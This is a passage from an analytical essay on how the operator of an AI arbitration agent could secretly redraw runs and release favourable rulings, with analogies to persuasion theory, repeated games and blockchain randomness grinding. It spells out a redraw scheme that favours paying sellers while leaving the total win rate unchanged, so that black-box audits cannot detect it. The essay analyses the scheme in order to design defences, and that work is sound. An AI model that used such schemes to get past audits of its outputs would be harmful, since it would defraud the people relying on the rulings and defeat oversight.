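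Detection is also harder because honest providers use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* sets the threshold of each test high enough to tolerate 16 to 19 such configurations. At those thresholds, adapted versions of the rank and discrepancy tests had zero power against 10% substitution with 200 requests. The paper's own method computes how improbable each response is under the advertised model, adjusts for a single overall temperature, and counts the responses that remain extremely improbable. With the same number of requests, its power against the main substitutes was between 0.33 and 1.00, depending on the model and the settings.

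That method works because another model sometimes writes text that the advertised model would almost never write. Selecting from honest draws produces such text much less often. By the np bound, an operator that draws twice can at most double the share of extremely surprising responses, and it has no reason to prefer them. If it released the more probable of two texts, the output would resemble sampling at a lower temperature, and much of the difference would probably pass as an honest setting under this method.

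Other audits check only which model is answering. *KBF* (2026) compares a service's answers with the official model's on questions near the limit of that model's knowledge. In its designers' tests, it detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms on 16 controls. The marketplace would pass this audit because it runs the advertised model. It would also pass a log-probability check, which Cai and colleagues consider the strongest software method against substitution, because the released text comes with the correct probabilities.

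*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a cheating provider as one that answers a fraction ε of requests from a different distribution. An operator that draws twice in 1% of disputes fits this description, with ε = 0.01 and best-of-two as the other distribution. But the paper's audit excludes changes of temperature and decoding, on the grounds that they earn a provider nothing extra under per-token billing. That reasoning doesn't apply to the marketplace, whose profit depends on the verdict. An operator can also select without changing the overall distribution of outputs, and no test on outputs can detect that.

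### The best of k models on a leaderboard

Developers also publish the best of several private attempts when the attempts are whole models. Singh and colleagues (2025) documented that, before one release, Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform where models compete head to head, and released the best. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) use this number as a reference and ask how many hidden variants a published lead could survive.

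The same formula for the best of n normal scores gives the inflation. If a company tests 27 equally good variants whose scores differ only by independent random errors, the best score is on average 2.0 standard errors too high. But variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, and choosing the best one gains nothing from errors that they all share. In Yang and Chen's model, a correlation of ρ between the variants' scores multiplies the inflation by √(1 − ρ). Repeated runs of an arbitration agent with fresh seeds are independent, so this reduction does not apply to them.

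The size of the discount depends on which correlation is used. In a family of small Qwen models that Yang and Chen fine-tuned, the correlation across all test questions pooled together was 0.90, which would reduce the inflation to 0.63 standard errors. But the leaderboard they audited ranks models by the plain average of their scores on several tests, so the relevant correlation is that of the averages. It was only 0.46, which implies an inflation of 1.47 standard errors. Short tests are noisier than long ones, and a mathematics test with 1,319 questions contributed 91% of the random variation in the Qwen models' average, compared with 9% from a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. This gap between the correlations is not universal. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects of the general-knowledge test rather than single questions, the correlation of the averages rose to 0.92.

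Yang and Chen then examined 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard in which one model ranked directly above another. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the company had tested only one model. Hidden selection can therefore change the conclusion in only three cases. The third-placed model's lead is no longer significant if the company tried three or more variants. The first-placed model's lead remains significant only if the hidden variants were very similar, with a correlation of at least 0.849 after adjustment for inputs that an auditor has to estimate. On a later version of the leaderboard, one lead remained significant after every adjustment that they report.

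Yang and Chen measure how fragile the published leads are. They do not estimate how many variants any company tried, because the public data contain no complete logs of the private candidates.

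## Selection that leaves the overall output distribution unchanged

So far the marketplace has wanted more rulings for sellers in general, and an auditor could catch it by counting those rulings. Now suppose that half the sellers secretly pay the marketplace for favourable treatment, and that whether a seller pays is unrelated to the strength of their case. The marketplace can give extra wins to the sellers who pay and take the same number from those who don't, so the total number of seller wins stays the same as under the reference policy.

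### Favouring the sellers who pay

The operator runs the agent once on each inconclusive dispute. If a paying seller loses or a non-paying seller wins, the operator redraws with probability 20/21 and releases the second ruling, whatever it is. Otherwise, the operator releases the first.

A paying seller wins either on the first run or on a redraw after losing the first:

0.3 + 0.7 × 20/21 × 0.3 = 0.5

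A non-paying seller wins if the operator lets a first win stand, or if it redraws and the seller wins again:

0.3 × 1/21 + 0.3 × 20/21 × 0.3 = 0.1

Half the sellers are in each group, so the overall rate is the average of 50% and 10%, which is the declared 30%. In 420 disputes, the average numbers are:

| | Paying sellers | Non-paying sellers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 210 | 210 | 420 |
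| Seller wins the first run | 63 | 63 | 126 |
| Operator redraws | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Redraw changes the verdict | 42 | 42 | 84 |
| Seller wins the released ruling | 105 | 21 | 126 |

The operator changes one verdict in five. At 2 cents a run, the 200 extra runs cost $4.

The cancellation holds for any probability, not just 0.3. If the agent rules for the seller with probability p and the operator redraws unwanted results with probability r, paying sellers' chance of winning rises by p(1 − p)r and the other sellers' chance falls by the same amount. The operator can therefore use the same redraw rate for strong and weak cases without knowing p. If only a tenth of sellers pay, the operator can redraw all their losses and one in nine of the other sellers' wins. Paying sellers then win 51% of their disputes, the others win 27.7%, and the overall win rate is still 30%.

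The wording of the rulings doesn't reveal the scheme either, because the operator looks only at the verdict and the payment when it decides whether to redraw. Its rulings for sellers therefore read like honest rulings for sellers, and likewise for buyers. The released texts follow exactly the reference policy's declared distribution, so the black-box tests described earlier cannot detect the scheme.

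An auditor who has the list of payers can easily detect the scheme by sorting the rulings by payment, because one group wins five times as often as the other. On average, about 68 rulings are enough to move the odds of cheating from even to 1,000 to 1. The operator therefore appears to meet the distribution standard only to someone who cannot see the payments. No seller in these disputes actually has the 30% chance of winning that the reference policy gives them all.

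Similarly, cryptographers have shown that a party who covertly uses a secret key to select among random outputs can plant a pattern in them that nobody without the key can distinguish from honest randomness.

The auditor may have something almost as useful as the list, such as the sellers' names. If each seller either always pays or never pays, its rulings tend to go the same way. Of sellers with two disputes each, 13% would win both, compared with 9% under honest sampling, and an auditor could usually detect the difference from the records of about 250 such sellers. But the operator can sell favourable treatment one dispute at a time. A seller who pays in half its disputes wins 50% of those and 10% of the rest, so it wins 30% overall, the same as under honest sampling.

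### Credible persuasion

Economists have studied a closely related problem. In Bayesian persuasion, a model that Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and commits in advance to a rule for what it will disclose. The receiver knows the rule, sees the message and chooses an action. The model assumes that the sender follows the rule, but outsiders often cannot check whether it does.

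Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, weaken that assumption. The receiver can observe only how often the sender uses each message, as when a university publishes its grade distribution. The sender can therefore switch undetected to any other rule that produces the same message frequencies. They call a disclosure rule credible if no such switch would benefit the sender, given how the receiver responds to the messages.

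Their main example is a used-car seller with 30% high-quality and 70% low-quality cars. A buyer will buy only if the chance of high quality is at least one half. The seller promises to pass every good car and three-sevenths of the bad ones, so that a pass means exactly even odds. It can then quietly reassign the grades. For every 100 cars:

| | Promised: pass | Promised: fail | After the switch: pass | After the switch: fail |
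|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Low quality | 30 | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

The seller earns 2 from each car it sells and values an unsold good car at 1, so the switch raises its payoff from 120 to 150. The buyers now get only bad cars, although the published totals have not changed. Buyers who foresee this ignore the grades, and in this example no credible rule leads to any sales.

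A school that grades students for employers has the same numbers but prefers placing good students to placing weak ones. It would lose money by swapping their grades, so the same rule is credible for the school.

Lin and Liu prove that a rule is credible exactly when it satisfies a condition called cyclical monotonicity. For any set of cases that can occur under the rule, each with its hidden state and the action that followed, rotating the actions among the cases must not raise the sender's total payoff. The condition always holds if the payoff is the sum of one part that depends only on the state and another that depends only on the action, because a rotation leaves the total of each part unchanged. This includes the case where the sender doesn't care about the state.

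In the marketplace, the hidden state is whether the seller pays and the action is the ruling. An honest lottery sometimes makes a paying seller lose and a non-paying seller win, and the operator must not benefit from swapping their rulings. The lottery also sometimes produces the opposite pair, so the operator must not benefit from the reverse swap either. Both conditions can hold only if the swap makes no difference to the operator. If outsiders check only the totals, a stochastic policy that can rule either way for any seller is therefore credible only if a win is worth the same to the operator whether or not the seller pays.

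The marketplace with a flat $5 commission passes this test. It gains from more seller wins but not from changing which cases sellers win, so an auditor who holds the total number of seller wins fixed removes its motive to manipulate the rulings. A marketplace that charged 5% of the price would fail even without bribes, because it would earn more from a seller's win on a $2,000 sale than on a $50 one. An auditor can see prices and sort the rulings by them, but can't sort by a secret payment or a private stake in one of the sellers.

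Some details of the model fit the marketplace less well. Lin and Liu's sender can attach any message to any case, whereas the operator has to redraw until the agent produces the ruling it wants. With a 30% chance per run, this is easy. Given unlimited redraws, the operator could let paying sellers win 60% of their disputes while other sellers win none. Lin and Liu also assume a population so large that chance variation disappears, but they show that their results approximately hold in a large finite sample where the sender has a quota for each message.

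Lin and Liu compare their work with Akbarpour and Li's research on auctions, which applies the possibility standard by treating a deviation as safe if honest conduct could have produced the same outcome. The receiver in Lin and Liu's model applies the stricter distribution standard, but the sender can still cheat.

### Mixed strategies that nobody can observe

In game theory, a mixed strategy is a stochastic policy that chooses among several actions with set probabilities. Anyone who wants to punish departures from such a policy faces the marketplace problem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) had to solve this problem to complete the main proof in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*.

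Fudenberg and Maskin study a game that the same players repeat indefinitely. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can, under some conditions, sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them. They do so by threatening to punish any deviator for a number of rounds, and the harshest punishments often require the punishers to act at random. Earlier proofs assumed that everyone could observe the probabilities a player used. Fudenberg and Maskin let players see only the actions. Players can then detect a punisher who takes an action outside the support (the set of actions their mixed strategy allows), but not one who chooses within the support with the wrong probabilities.

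Their solution is to remove the motive. Suppose a punisher should choose between two actions with equal probability, and one of them pays it $1 more. The players arrange the later rounds so that it loses $1, adjusted for the delay, for each time it took the better-paid action. If it took that action six times, it loses $6. The punisher ends up equally well off whichever of the two actions it takes, so it may as well randomise as instructed. If it takes any other action, the others notice and punish it.

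A regulator could do the same in the marketplace by taking back the $5 commission whenever a seller wins. The operator would then have no financial reason to redraw for sellers in general. But this method requires the regulator to know what each action is worth to the operator, whereas payoffs in Fudenberg and Maskin's game are common knowledge. If some sellers secretly pay the operator $3 for each win, the regulator won't know to take that back, and the operator will still gain $3 by redrawing for them.

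Removing the motive can also lower a player's payoff. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, consider one lasting player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once. A marketplace and its occasional buyers are in a similar position. The lasting player may have to randomise to get the others to cooperate. If nobody can observe its probabilities, a penalty has to follow a result in its favour, and a reward has to follow an unfavourable one. Because the player values the present at least slightly more than the future, this arrangement lowers the highest payoff it can achieve in equilibrium.

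The loss disappears if the others can observe the mixed strategy, by which Fudenberg and colleagues mean that the others can inspect the result of the player's randomising device afterwards. An honest operator might therefore want others to be able to inspect its random draws, for its own benefit.

### Quotas

A quota is another way to constrain someone whose individual choices nobody can check. It would require the marketplace to rule for the seller in exactly 30 of every 100 inconclusive disputes. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) gives the main theoretical case for quotas, and the case is strong for the problem it addresses.

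In one of Jackson and Sonnenschein's examples, two people have to choose between options a and b. Each privately favours one of them, either mildly (strength 1) or strongly (strength 2), and the four possible types are equally likely. If they make only one such decision, both will claim to care strongly. Jackson and Sonnenschein instead link many such decisions and give each person a budget of claims that matches the known distribution, so each must report every type on exactly a quarter of the decisions. Someone who uses a "strong" claim on a decision they care little about has one fewer for the decisions they care about a lot. The best they can do is to report as truthfully as the budget allows.

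The general theorem covers any finite decision problem in which the participants' preferences are independent and private. As the number of linked decisions grows, the participants' average utilities in every equilibrium approach what they would get if everyone told the truth. The mechanism needs no money and resists coalitions. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the definition of approximate truthfulness, but confirms the theorem and shows that the fraction of lies still goes to zero.

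The theorem requires the rule that the group wants to carry out to be ex ante Pareto efficient, a condition that Jackson and Sonnenschein describe as essential. This means that, judged before anyone learns their preferences, no other rule would make someone better off on average without making someone else worse off. People therefore do not gain by swapping their reports between two decisions, because a swap that helped them would have been an improvement to the rule itself.

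The honest lottery fails this condition. If we set aside the payments themselves and judge the rules before anyone knows which disputes will involve a paying seller, each seller has a 30% chance of winning under both the lottery and the crooked scheme, but the operator does better under the scheme. Someone with a quota has an incentive to use it where they value it most. The voting mechanism is designed to create that incentive, but here it encourages the operator to give its 30 wins to sellers who pay.

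A strict quota also makes dishonest changes harder to detect, because even an honest operator has to change some rulings to meet it. Honest draws rarely produce exactly 30 wins in 100 disputes. They miss by between three and four on average, so somebody has to choose that many rulings to change. The proportion changed shrinks as the quota covers more disputes, roughly inversely with the square root of their number, and is under 0.4% at 10,000 disputes. If the operator fills the quota over time, anyone who has kept count can tell when the 30 wins are used up and every remaining seller must lose.

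Finer quotas catch some deviations that an overall quota misses. To stop coalitions, Jackson and Sonnenschein check each person's totals, and also check that the other participants' reports have the right frequencies across the decisions where one participant reported a given type. An auditor can set quotas only for groups it can identify, but it could similarly require a 30% rate within each price band, product category and country. This would catch an operator that favours expensive sales. It wouldn't catch one that favours paying sellers if payment is unrelated to those features, because the wins and losses would still cancel within each group.

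### Whether a longer audit would help

The marketplace might answer that nobody can run such a scheme forever. It has a reputation to protect, auditors can keep records for decades, and getting caught once would cost it more than the payments bring in.

This reply works if the scheme shifts the total even slightly, because the auditor can then detect it with a long enough record. But if the operator sells favours dispute by dispute and the auditor sees nothing related to the payments, the whole public record has the same probability distribution as an honest one. Any fine, bonus or lost business that depends on this record then has the same expected value whether or not the operator cheats, however many years the record covers and however heavy the penalty.

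Repeated games with noisy public information pose the same difficulty. In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994) prove a version of the folk theorem for players who see only public results that depend partly on chance. Their central condition requires that deviations by any two players affect the probabilities of public results differently, so that the players can tell statistically whom to punish. The marketplace's scheme is even harder to punish because it leaves those probabilities unchanged.

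Reputation also has limits when the promised conduct is random. In *Persuasion for the Long Run*, Best and Quigley (2017) study a long-lived sender who advises a series of short-lived receivers and has only its future credibility at stake. They find that a patient sender can do as well as one that commits in advance only if monitoring is perfect and the best rule is partitional. A rule is partitional if each state always leads to the same message, so a lottery over rulings does not qualify.

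The published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, gives a more favorable result for one design. If the public record shows only coarse summary statistics of past accuracy, as many online rating systems do, the sender can do as well as it would with commitment. But whoever compiles these statistics must learn the true state after each piece of advice and compare the two, so the result doesn't support auditing totals alone. For the marketplace, the equivalent would be a record that matches each ruling with who had paid.

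*Honestly Dishonest*, a paper on the same commitment problem, proposes a way to make the randomness checkable. A device called a "Coin and Cup" produces a random value in each period. The sender sees this value before giving advice, while everyone else sees it only afterwards, together with the true state. The sender follows a fixed rule that turns the state and the random value into advice. The advice looks random to the receiver when it arrives, but anyone can check later that the sender applied the rule. In the arbitration example, the random value could be the number u, with the seller winning whenever u is below 0.3. An auditor who later learns u can check each ruling separately without a list of payers, provided that the operator could not choose u or draw it again.

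Another approach is to establish how many draws the operator could have made. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) analyse a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run more and report only the results it likes. They compare the sender to drug companies, which must register some trials in advance but sometimes conceal or delay unfavourable results from later ones. If the receiver knows the sender can run exactly t extra experiments, the sender can prove it is hiding nothing by running t uninformative ones and disclosing them all. It then does as well as if it could commit to disclosing everything.

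This no longer works if the receiver is uncertain enough about the limit and the sender could gain by selective reporting after its best initial experiment. The receiver cannot tell a sender with nothing more to show from one that is hiding a result, and the sender's payoff is lower than it would be with commitment. A marketplace that pays 2 cents per run would find it hard to convince buyers of any particular limit.

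## Grinding attacks on randomness in blockchain protocols

Blockchain designers have had to deal with output grinding for years, and because the protocols' rules are public, researchers can calculate quite precisely what an attacker gains from it. *Taming Iterative Grinding Attacks on Blockchain Beacons* (Gaži, Quader and Russell, 2025) describes the grinding of randomness beacons in nearly the same terms used for selective resampling.

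A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers extend one block at a time. The proposer of a block earns a reward and chooses which transactions go in. In Bitcoin, would-be proposers race to compute hashes, so their chances of winning are proportional to their computing power. Proof-of-stake protocols replace this costly race with a lottery. Participants lock up coins as their stake, and someone with 10% of the stake should propose about 10% of the blocks.

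The lottery needs random numbers that nobody can predict or influence. But a blockchain has no trusted party to supply them, so the participants have to supply them, and they all want to win. The marketplace likewise has a stake in the outcome when it draws the seeds for its own arbitration agent.

### Early stake grinding

The simplest design takes its randomness from the chain itself, for instance by hashing the latest block to choose the next proposer. But the current proposer writes that block and can change the hash by reordering the transactions, shifting the timestamp or adding a pointless payment to itself. It can therefore try different versions of the block until the hash selects it again.

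A proposer with 1% of the stake needs to try about 100 variants on average. Computing the hashes takes about a microsecond, based on the Cardano developers' figure of 0.01 microseconds per hash. The proposer can then do the same on the next block, and so keep control of the chain with a tiny stake. Bitcoin doesn't have this problem because every try requires as much work as an honest attempt.

*Ouroboros*, the paper that introduced Cardano's family of protocols, describes the general version of the attack, in which an adversary simulates the protocol with different sequences of participants until it finds a continuation that favours its own accounts.

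### Tossing a coin together

An obvious improvement is for the participants to toss a coin jointly. Each one commits to a secret random number, and once all the commitments are public, everyone reveals their number. The protocol combines the numbers with XOR, a bit-by-bit operation whose result is random as long as at least one input is random and independent of the others.

The last person to reveal can bias the result. They have seen everyone else's number, so they can compute the result with and without their own. The commitment stops them from changing their number, but they can stay silent if they prefer the result without it.

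The first version of Ouroboros closes this gap with publicly verifiable secret sharing:

1. Each committee member commits to a random number and splits it into encrypted shares, one for each of the other members. Anyone can check that the shares are consistent.
2. The members reveal their numbers.
3. If someone refuses, the others pool their shares and reconstruct the missing number.
4. The protocol combines all the numbers.

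Refusing to reveal no longer changes anything, provided that enough of the other members are honest. The drawback is the amount of communication. According to Cardano's *Ouroboros Randomness Generation Sub-Protocol*, the number of messages grows with the square of the committee's size, so a committee ten times as large needs a hundred times as many. This limited how many people could take part, and Cardano moved to a design that needs less communication but that an attacker can bias.

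### What VRFs leave open

In Ouroboros Praos, the less resource-intensive design, each block carries the output of its proposer's verifiable random function (VRF). The protocol hashes these outputs together to get the random value for a later epoch (a five-day period). Because a VRF has only one valid output for a given key and input, a proposer can't search for a better contribution and can only decide whether to publish its block.

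Within an epoch, Praos first waits until everyone agrees on how much stake each participant holds, so that an attacker can't move coins between accounts to suit the random value. It then collects contributions to that value for long enough to include at least one honest block, and finally waits for everyone to agree on the same chain.

The attacker can't predict the random value until it sees the last honest block of the collection period, so it can grind only after that block. If it controls the final x blocks of the period, it can publish or skip each one, and so choose from up to 2^x random values. For each value, it can privately compute when it would propose blocks in the next epoch, but not when honest participants would.

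Such runs are rare for small stakeholders. Ignoring forks (competing versions of the chain, which can improve the attacker's odds), an attacker with 5% of the stake would control the last five blocks once in 3.2 million epochs, or about 44,000 years. An attacker with 20% would do so about once in 43 years. Controlling those five blocks would give either attacker only 32 options.

Gaži and colleagues prove that the Praos beacon is secure against an attacker with up to about 12% of the stake, even if the attacker has enough computing power to evaluate every option. The proof accounts for attacks that build up over many epochs, which can happen because each biased random value helps determine who contributes to the next one.

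Algorand, another proof-of-stake blockchain, also relies on VRFs. In each round, every participant computes a VRF output from the current seed, and the participant with the lowest stake-adjusted output becomes the proposer. The proposer's output then determines the next seed. An attacker that holds the two lowest outputs can choose between two seeds, because it can withhold the lowest output and let the second-lowest win. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024) cites an earlier calculation for protocols of this kind, in which a well-connected attacker with 10% of the stake proposes between 10.08% and 10.15% of the blocks.

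### RANDAO and the final slots

Ethereum divides time into slots of 12 seconds and epochs of 32 slots, with one proposer per slot. Its beacon, RANDAO, is a running value that changes with each block:

1. The proposer signs the number of the current epoch with its private key. Only one signature is valid, and nobody else can compute it.
2. The protocol hashes the signature and combines it with the running value by XOR.
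3. If the proposer skips its slot, the running value stays as it was.
4. The value at the end of the epoch determines the 32 proposers of the epoch after next.

*RANDAO-based RNG* (2024) calls the resulting weakness the last-revealer attack. An attacker who controls the last two slots of an epoch can publish both blocks, only the first, only the second, or neither, and each choice produces a different list of future proposers. With the last k slots, the attacker has 2^k lists to choose from. Skipping an earlier slot is pointless, because an honest block will randomise the value again before the epoch ends.

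To choose a different list, the attacker must skip blocks and lose their rewards. Alpturer and Weinberg calculate the strategy that best balances this trade-off in the long run. For each available list, the attacker counts the slots it would get, subtracts the blocks it would have to skip, and adds a bonus for any final slots on that list, since those would let it choose again.

For example, an attacker with 20% of the stake gets 6.4 slots per epoch on average. Suppose it controls the last slot, and publishing would give it six future slots while skipping would give it eight, including the final one. Skipping forfeits one block, which leaves seven. Alpturer and Weinberg value a single final slot at an extra 0.90 blocks for this attacker, so it skips, because skipping is worth 7.90 blocks and publishing is worth six.

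The value of 0.90 is close to the result of the best-of-two calculation for hidden draws. The better of two random lists gives this attacker about 1.3 more slots than average. Because the attacker must give up a block to get the second list, its average gain falls to a little over 0.8. Most of the rest of the 0.90 comes from the chance to manipulate again.

The table shows the results for several stakes. Ethereum has 7,200 slots a day, so even a small percentage gain adds up.

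| Stake | Share of slots with the best strategy | Relative gain | Extra slots per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.001% | 0.1% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 5.048% | 1.0% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 10.188% | 1.9% | 14 |
| 20% | 20.678% | 3.4% | 49 |
| 30% | 31.452% | 4.8% | 105 |
| 45% | 48.492% | 7.8% | 251 |

The gains are small because an attacker with 20% of the stake doesn't hold the last slot in 80% of epochs, and in another 16% holds the last slot but not the one before it. The marketplace, by contrast, can redraw in every dispute and pays only for the run.

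Skipped slots are also public. Alpturer and Weinberg examined about four million Ethereum slots and found that proposers missed 0.95% of them, with no significant rise at the end of epochs. An attacker with 20% of the stake who followed the optimal strategy would leave the last slot empty in roughly 7% of epochs, which should be easy to see. This is good evidence against large-scale manipulation in that period, though small or occasional manipulation could have gone unnoticed among the ordinary misses. Alpturer and Weinberg leave open whether an attacker could profit while missing every slot position equally often.

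### When some blocks are worth more

These figures treat all blocks as equally valuable, but a proposer can sometimes earn far more by choosing and ordering transactions to its own advantage. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) extends the calculation to these rewards, known as maximal extractable value (MEV).

Rolling part of a skipped block's reward over to the next block makes little difference. With 40% rollover, an attacker with 20% of the stake gets 20.70% of the rewards, compared with 20.68% without rollover. Bonuses for consecutive blocks matter much more. In one model, a proposer earns ten extra block rewards whenever it controls at least five blocks in a row, perhaps because this lets it manipulate a price that other contracts rely on. An attacker with 30% of the stake then earns about 10% more by manipulating the randomness than by behaving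 honestly, compared with 4.8% more when all blocks pay the same.

Alpturer and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and they note that there is little sign of systematic multi-block extraction on Ethereum today. Their model leaves out forking, which other researchers have studied, and attackers who adapt to what they see during an epoch.

They also examine two remedies. The first is longer epochs, which reduce the relative gain in all their models. The second is a fine for skipped slots, which increases towards the end of the epoch and with the number of skips. In their example, missing only the last slot costs eight times as much as missing only the eighth from last. A large enough fine makes honest behaviour practically optimal. People who run a single machine at home miss 1–2% of their slots by accident, but these misses are scattered, so a fine aimed at the final slots costs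 them much less than a flat one would.

### What grinding costs on Cardano

Cardano's developers estimate that a grinding attack costs about $56 with 20 controlled blocks and about $3.1 billion with 50. Each additional block doubles the number of candidates.

The computation required also depends on how carefully the attacker evaluates each candidate. Cardano compares four scenarios, from a quick look (Ant Glance) to a thorough evaluation (Owl Survey), which takes about two million times as much computation. With 50 blocks, the quick version is still trivial for any adversary, while the thorough one is borderline infeasible.

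The formula for the time per candidate explains this gap. On average, the attacker has to hash half its controlled blocks into the random value, which takes about 0.1 microseconds for 20 blocks. To learn its slots for a whole epoch, it also has to evaluate a VRF for each of 432,000 slots, which takes 0.43 seconds at a microsecond each. It may then need more time to judge how useful the resulting schedule is.

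These prices assume that the attacker already controls the blocks, which is the harder part. Cardano's *Ouroboros Randomness Manipulation* describes attacks as much more feasible above 20% of the total stake, and as highly unlikely over long periods for an attacker with 5%. In March 2025, 20% of the stake was 4.36 billion coins, which would have cost billions of dollars. The 20% figure is an estimate of where attacks become practical, so it doesn't conflict with the proof that the beacon is secure up to about 12%. The same document lists as an open question whether anyone is already manipulating the randomness, and how to detect it.

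### Verifiable delay functions

A grinder must know the result of each candidate before it decides which blocks to publish. A verifiable delay function (VDF) takes a set amount of time to compute, even with many processors, but anyone can check its output quickly. If the protocol passes the combined value through a VDF that takes longer than the time left to decide, the last proposer must publish or skip before it can know which is better.

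The usual construction starts with a number x and squares it T times, which gives

y = x^(2^T)

Each squaring uses the result of the previous one, so extra processors don't speed up the calculation. It takes place in a mathematical group whose size nobody knows. Anyone who knew the size could reduce the enormous exponent and skip most of the work.

In a version by Wesolowski, the prover also supplies a short proof. Hashing x and y together gives a prime p. The prover divides 2^T by p, ignores the remainder, and raises x to the quotient to get the proof π. The verifier computes only the remainder r and checks that π^p · x^r = y. Real values of T run into the millions, but with T = 10 and p = 7, for example, 2^10 = 1,024 = 7 × 146 + 2. The proof is x^146, and raising it to the seventh power and multiplying by x² gives x^1,024.

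Unlike a VRF, a VDF needs no secret key. Anyone can compute the output once the input is public, so nobody can block an unwelcome result by withholding it.

The delay prevents grinding only if attackers' hardware is no faster than the designers assumed. In the Chia blockchain's VDF project, specialised chips are up to five times as fast as ordinary processors, and Ethereum's researchers allowed for a factor of ten. A proposer with only the last slot has 12 seconds to decide. If an ordinary computer needs 60 seconds for the VDF, a chip ten times as fast needs six, and the proposer can still compare both options. To prevent this, the VDF would have to take more than 120 seconds on an ordinary computer, and longer still if the proposer controls several final slots and can start earlier.

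In *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons*, Shang and Chen (2026) reason that an attacker will buy faster hardware if the expected reward exceeds its cost. Using cloud prices, hardware benchmarks and data on transaction profits, they conclude that many proposed delays of a few seconds are insecure under plausible conditions.

Ethereum studied VDFs and decided against them. According to Cardano's account, the reasons were that VDFs are difficult to deploy and that specialised hardware could concentrate power in a few hands.

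### Making each attempt expensive

Cardano's *Ouroboros Phalanx* proposes using VDFs to make each grinding attempt require more computation, rather than to make grinding impossible. Before an epoch's random value becomes final, the network would have to complete a VDF computation that takes 12 hours on ordinary processors. The protocol would split it into 82 parts, and the first proposer in each one-hour interval would do one part, which takes about 527 seconds. Checking each proof takes about 15 milliseconds.

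Honest participants share the work of doing the computation once per epoch, but a grinder has to repeat all of it for every candidate. The parts can run in parallel, so an attacker with enough machines could still evaluate a candidate quickly. The protection therefore comes mainly from the amount of computation grinding requires.

Cardano says that Phalanx would multiply the computation needed for grinding by about 10^10, but by its own formula this holds only for the kind of attack with the quickest attempts. If the attacker has chips ten times as fast as ordinary processors, the VDF adds 4,320 seconds of computation to each attempt. That is about 40 billion times the 0.1 microseconds that a quick attempt takes, but only about 10,000 times the 0.43 seconds it takes to check a full epoch. The factor of 40 billion cancels the benefit of about 35 controlled blocks, and the factor of 10,000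 cancels about 13.

Cardano also expects transactions to settle 20–30% faster. By the np bound, an attacker who can try R candidates can make a harmful event at most R times as likely. Users have to wait until this increased risk falls to an acceptable level, so they can wait less if the attacker can try fewer candidates.

Phalanx is still a proposal and would require every node to adopt new consensus rules. Cardano also points to research on randomness beacons that would rule out grinding completely.

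### Re-rolling a random mint

An attacker who can cancel a draw doesn't have to influence the randomness. In May 2021, the studio Larva Labs released Meebits, a collection of 20,000 digital characters sold as Ethereum tokens. The program that created them assigned each buyer a random character in the same transaction as the purchase. Some characters were much rarer than others, and a list matching each character's number to its features had become public.

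One buyer wrote a program that requested a character, checked its number, and made the transaction fail if the character wasn't rare. An Ethereum transaction either completes in full or has no effect, so the failure undid the purchase and returned the character to the pool. The buyer lost only the transaction fee and could try again. After several hours, the buyer obtained a rare character, number 16647, and reportedly sold it for 200 ether, then worth about $700,000.

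This is almost exactly how the marketplace practises selective resampling. The remedy is to have the buyer pay in one transaction and the program pick the character using randomness from a later block, so that the buyer can no longer cancel after seeing the result.

Unlike the marketplace, Ethereum records failed transactions and the fees paid for them, so anyone could count the buyer's attempts afterwards.

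### How the analogy carries over to an AI agent

| Element | Ethereum proposer | Meebits buyer | Operator of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate value | A random value that sets future proposers | A character's number | The output of one run |
| Number of candidates | Up to 2^k from k final slots | One per transaction | One per run |
| Cost per try | A little computation | A transaction fee | One run of the model, or 2 cents in the arbitration example |
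| What the attacker forfeits | The reward for each skipped block | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| What outsiders see | An empty slot | A failed transaction | Nothing |
| Remedy | Recovering missing contributions, a VDF, or fines for skipping | Payment before the draw | A seed the operator can't choose and a record of every run |

A processor can compute a billion hashes in ten seconds, whereas a billion runs of the arbitration agent would cost $20 million. An operator therefore can't search for outputs as rare as the schedules a blockchain attacker can search for. But the marketplace only wants a ruling that the agent gives often, which it can get for a few cents. Making each attempt more expensive, as Phalanx does, would work badly here. To deter the marketplace, a run would have to cost more than the $1.50 a redraw is worth to it, which is 75 times the current cost. Honest operators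 would have to pay this for every dispute, whereas Cardano's participants share one computation per epoch.

AI outputs also aren't subject to a public consensus rule. Ethereum's nodes reject a block with the wrong signature, so a proposer can contribute either its one valid value or nothing, and only in its own slot. An AI operator can run the model at any time, with any seed, and no network checks the output or detects a missing one. Fines for skipped slots work because everyone can see an empty slot. A similar fine for discarded outputs would work only if others could see the discarded runs.

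Finally, the operator judges its candidates by their content. A proposer cares about a RANDAO value only for the slots it brings, so Alpturer and Weinberg could calculate the best strategy and the most anyone can gain from it. A ruling's value can depend on its wording or on a secret payment, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for the marketplace. The operator may also need a person or another model to judge each candidate, which adds work to each try.

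## What replaying an output with its seed proves

Ethereum's nodes can check a proposer's contribution by themselves, because only one signature is valid. An auditor can check an AI ruling in a similar way if the operator publishes the seed with it. In a replay check, the auditor recomputes the output from the model, the input and the seed, and compares the result with the released text. This catches an operator that ran the wrong model or edited the text, but not one that tried ten seeds and published the output it liked.

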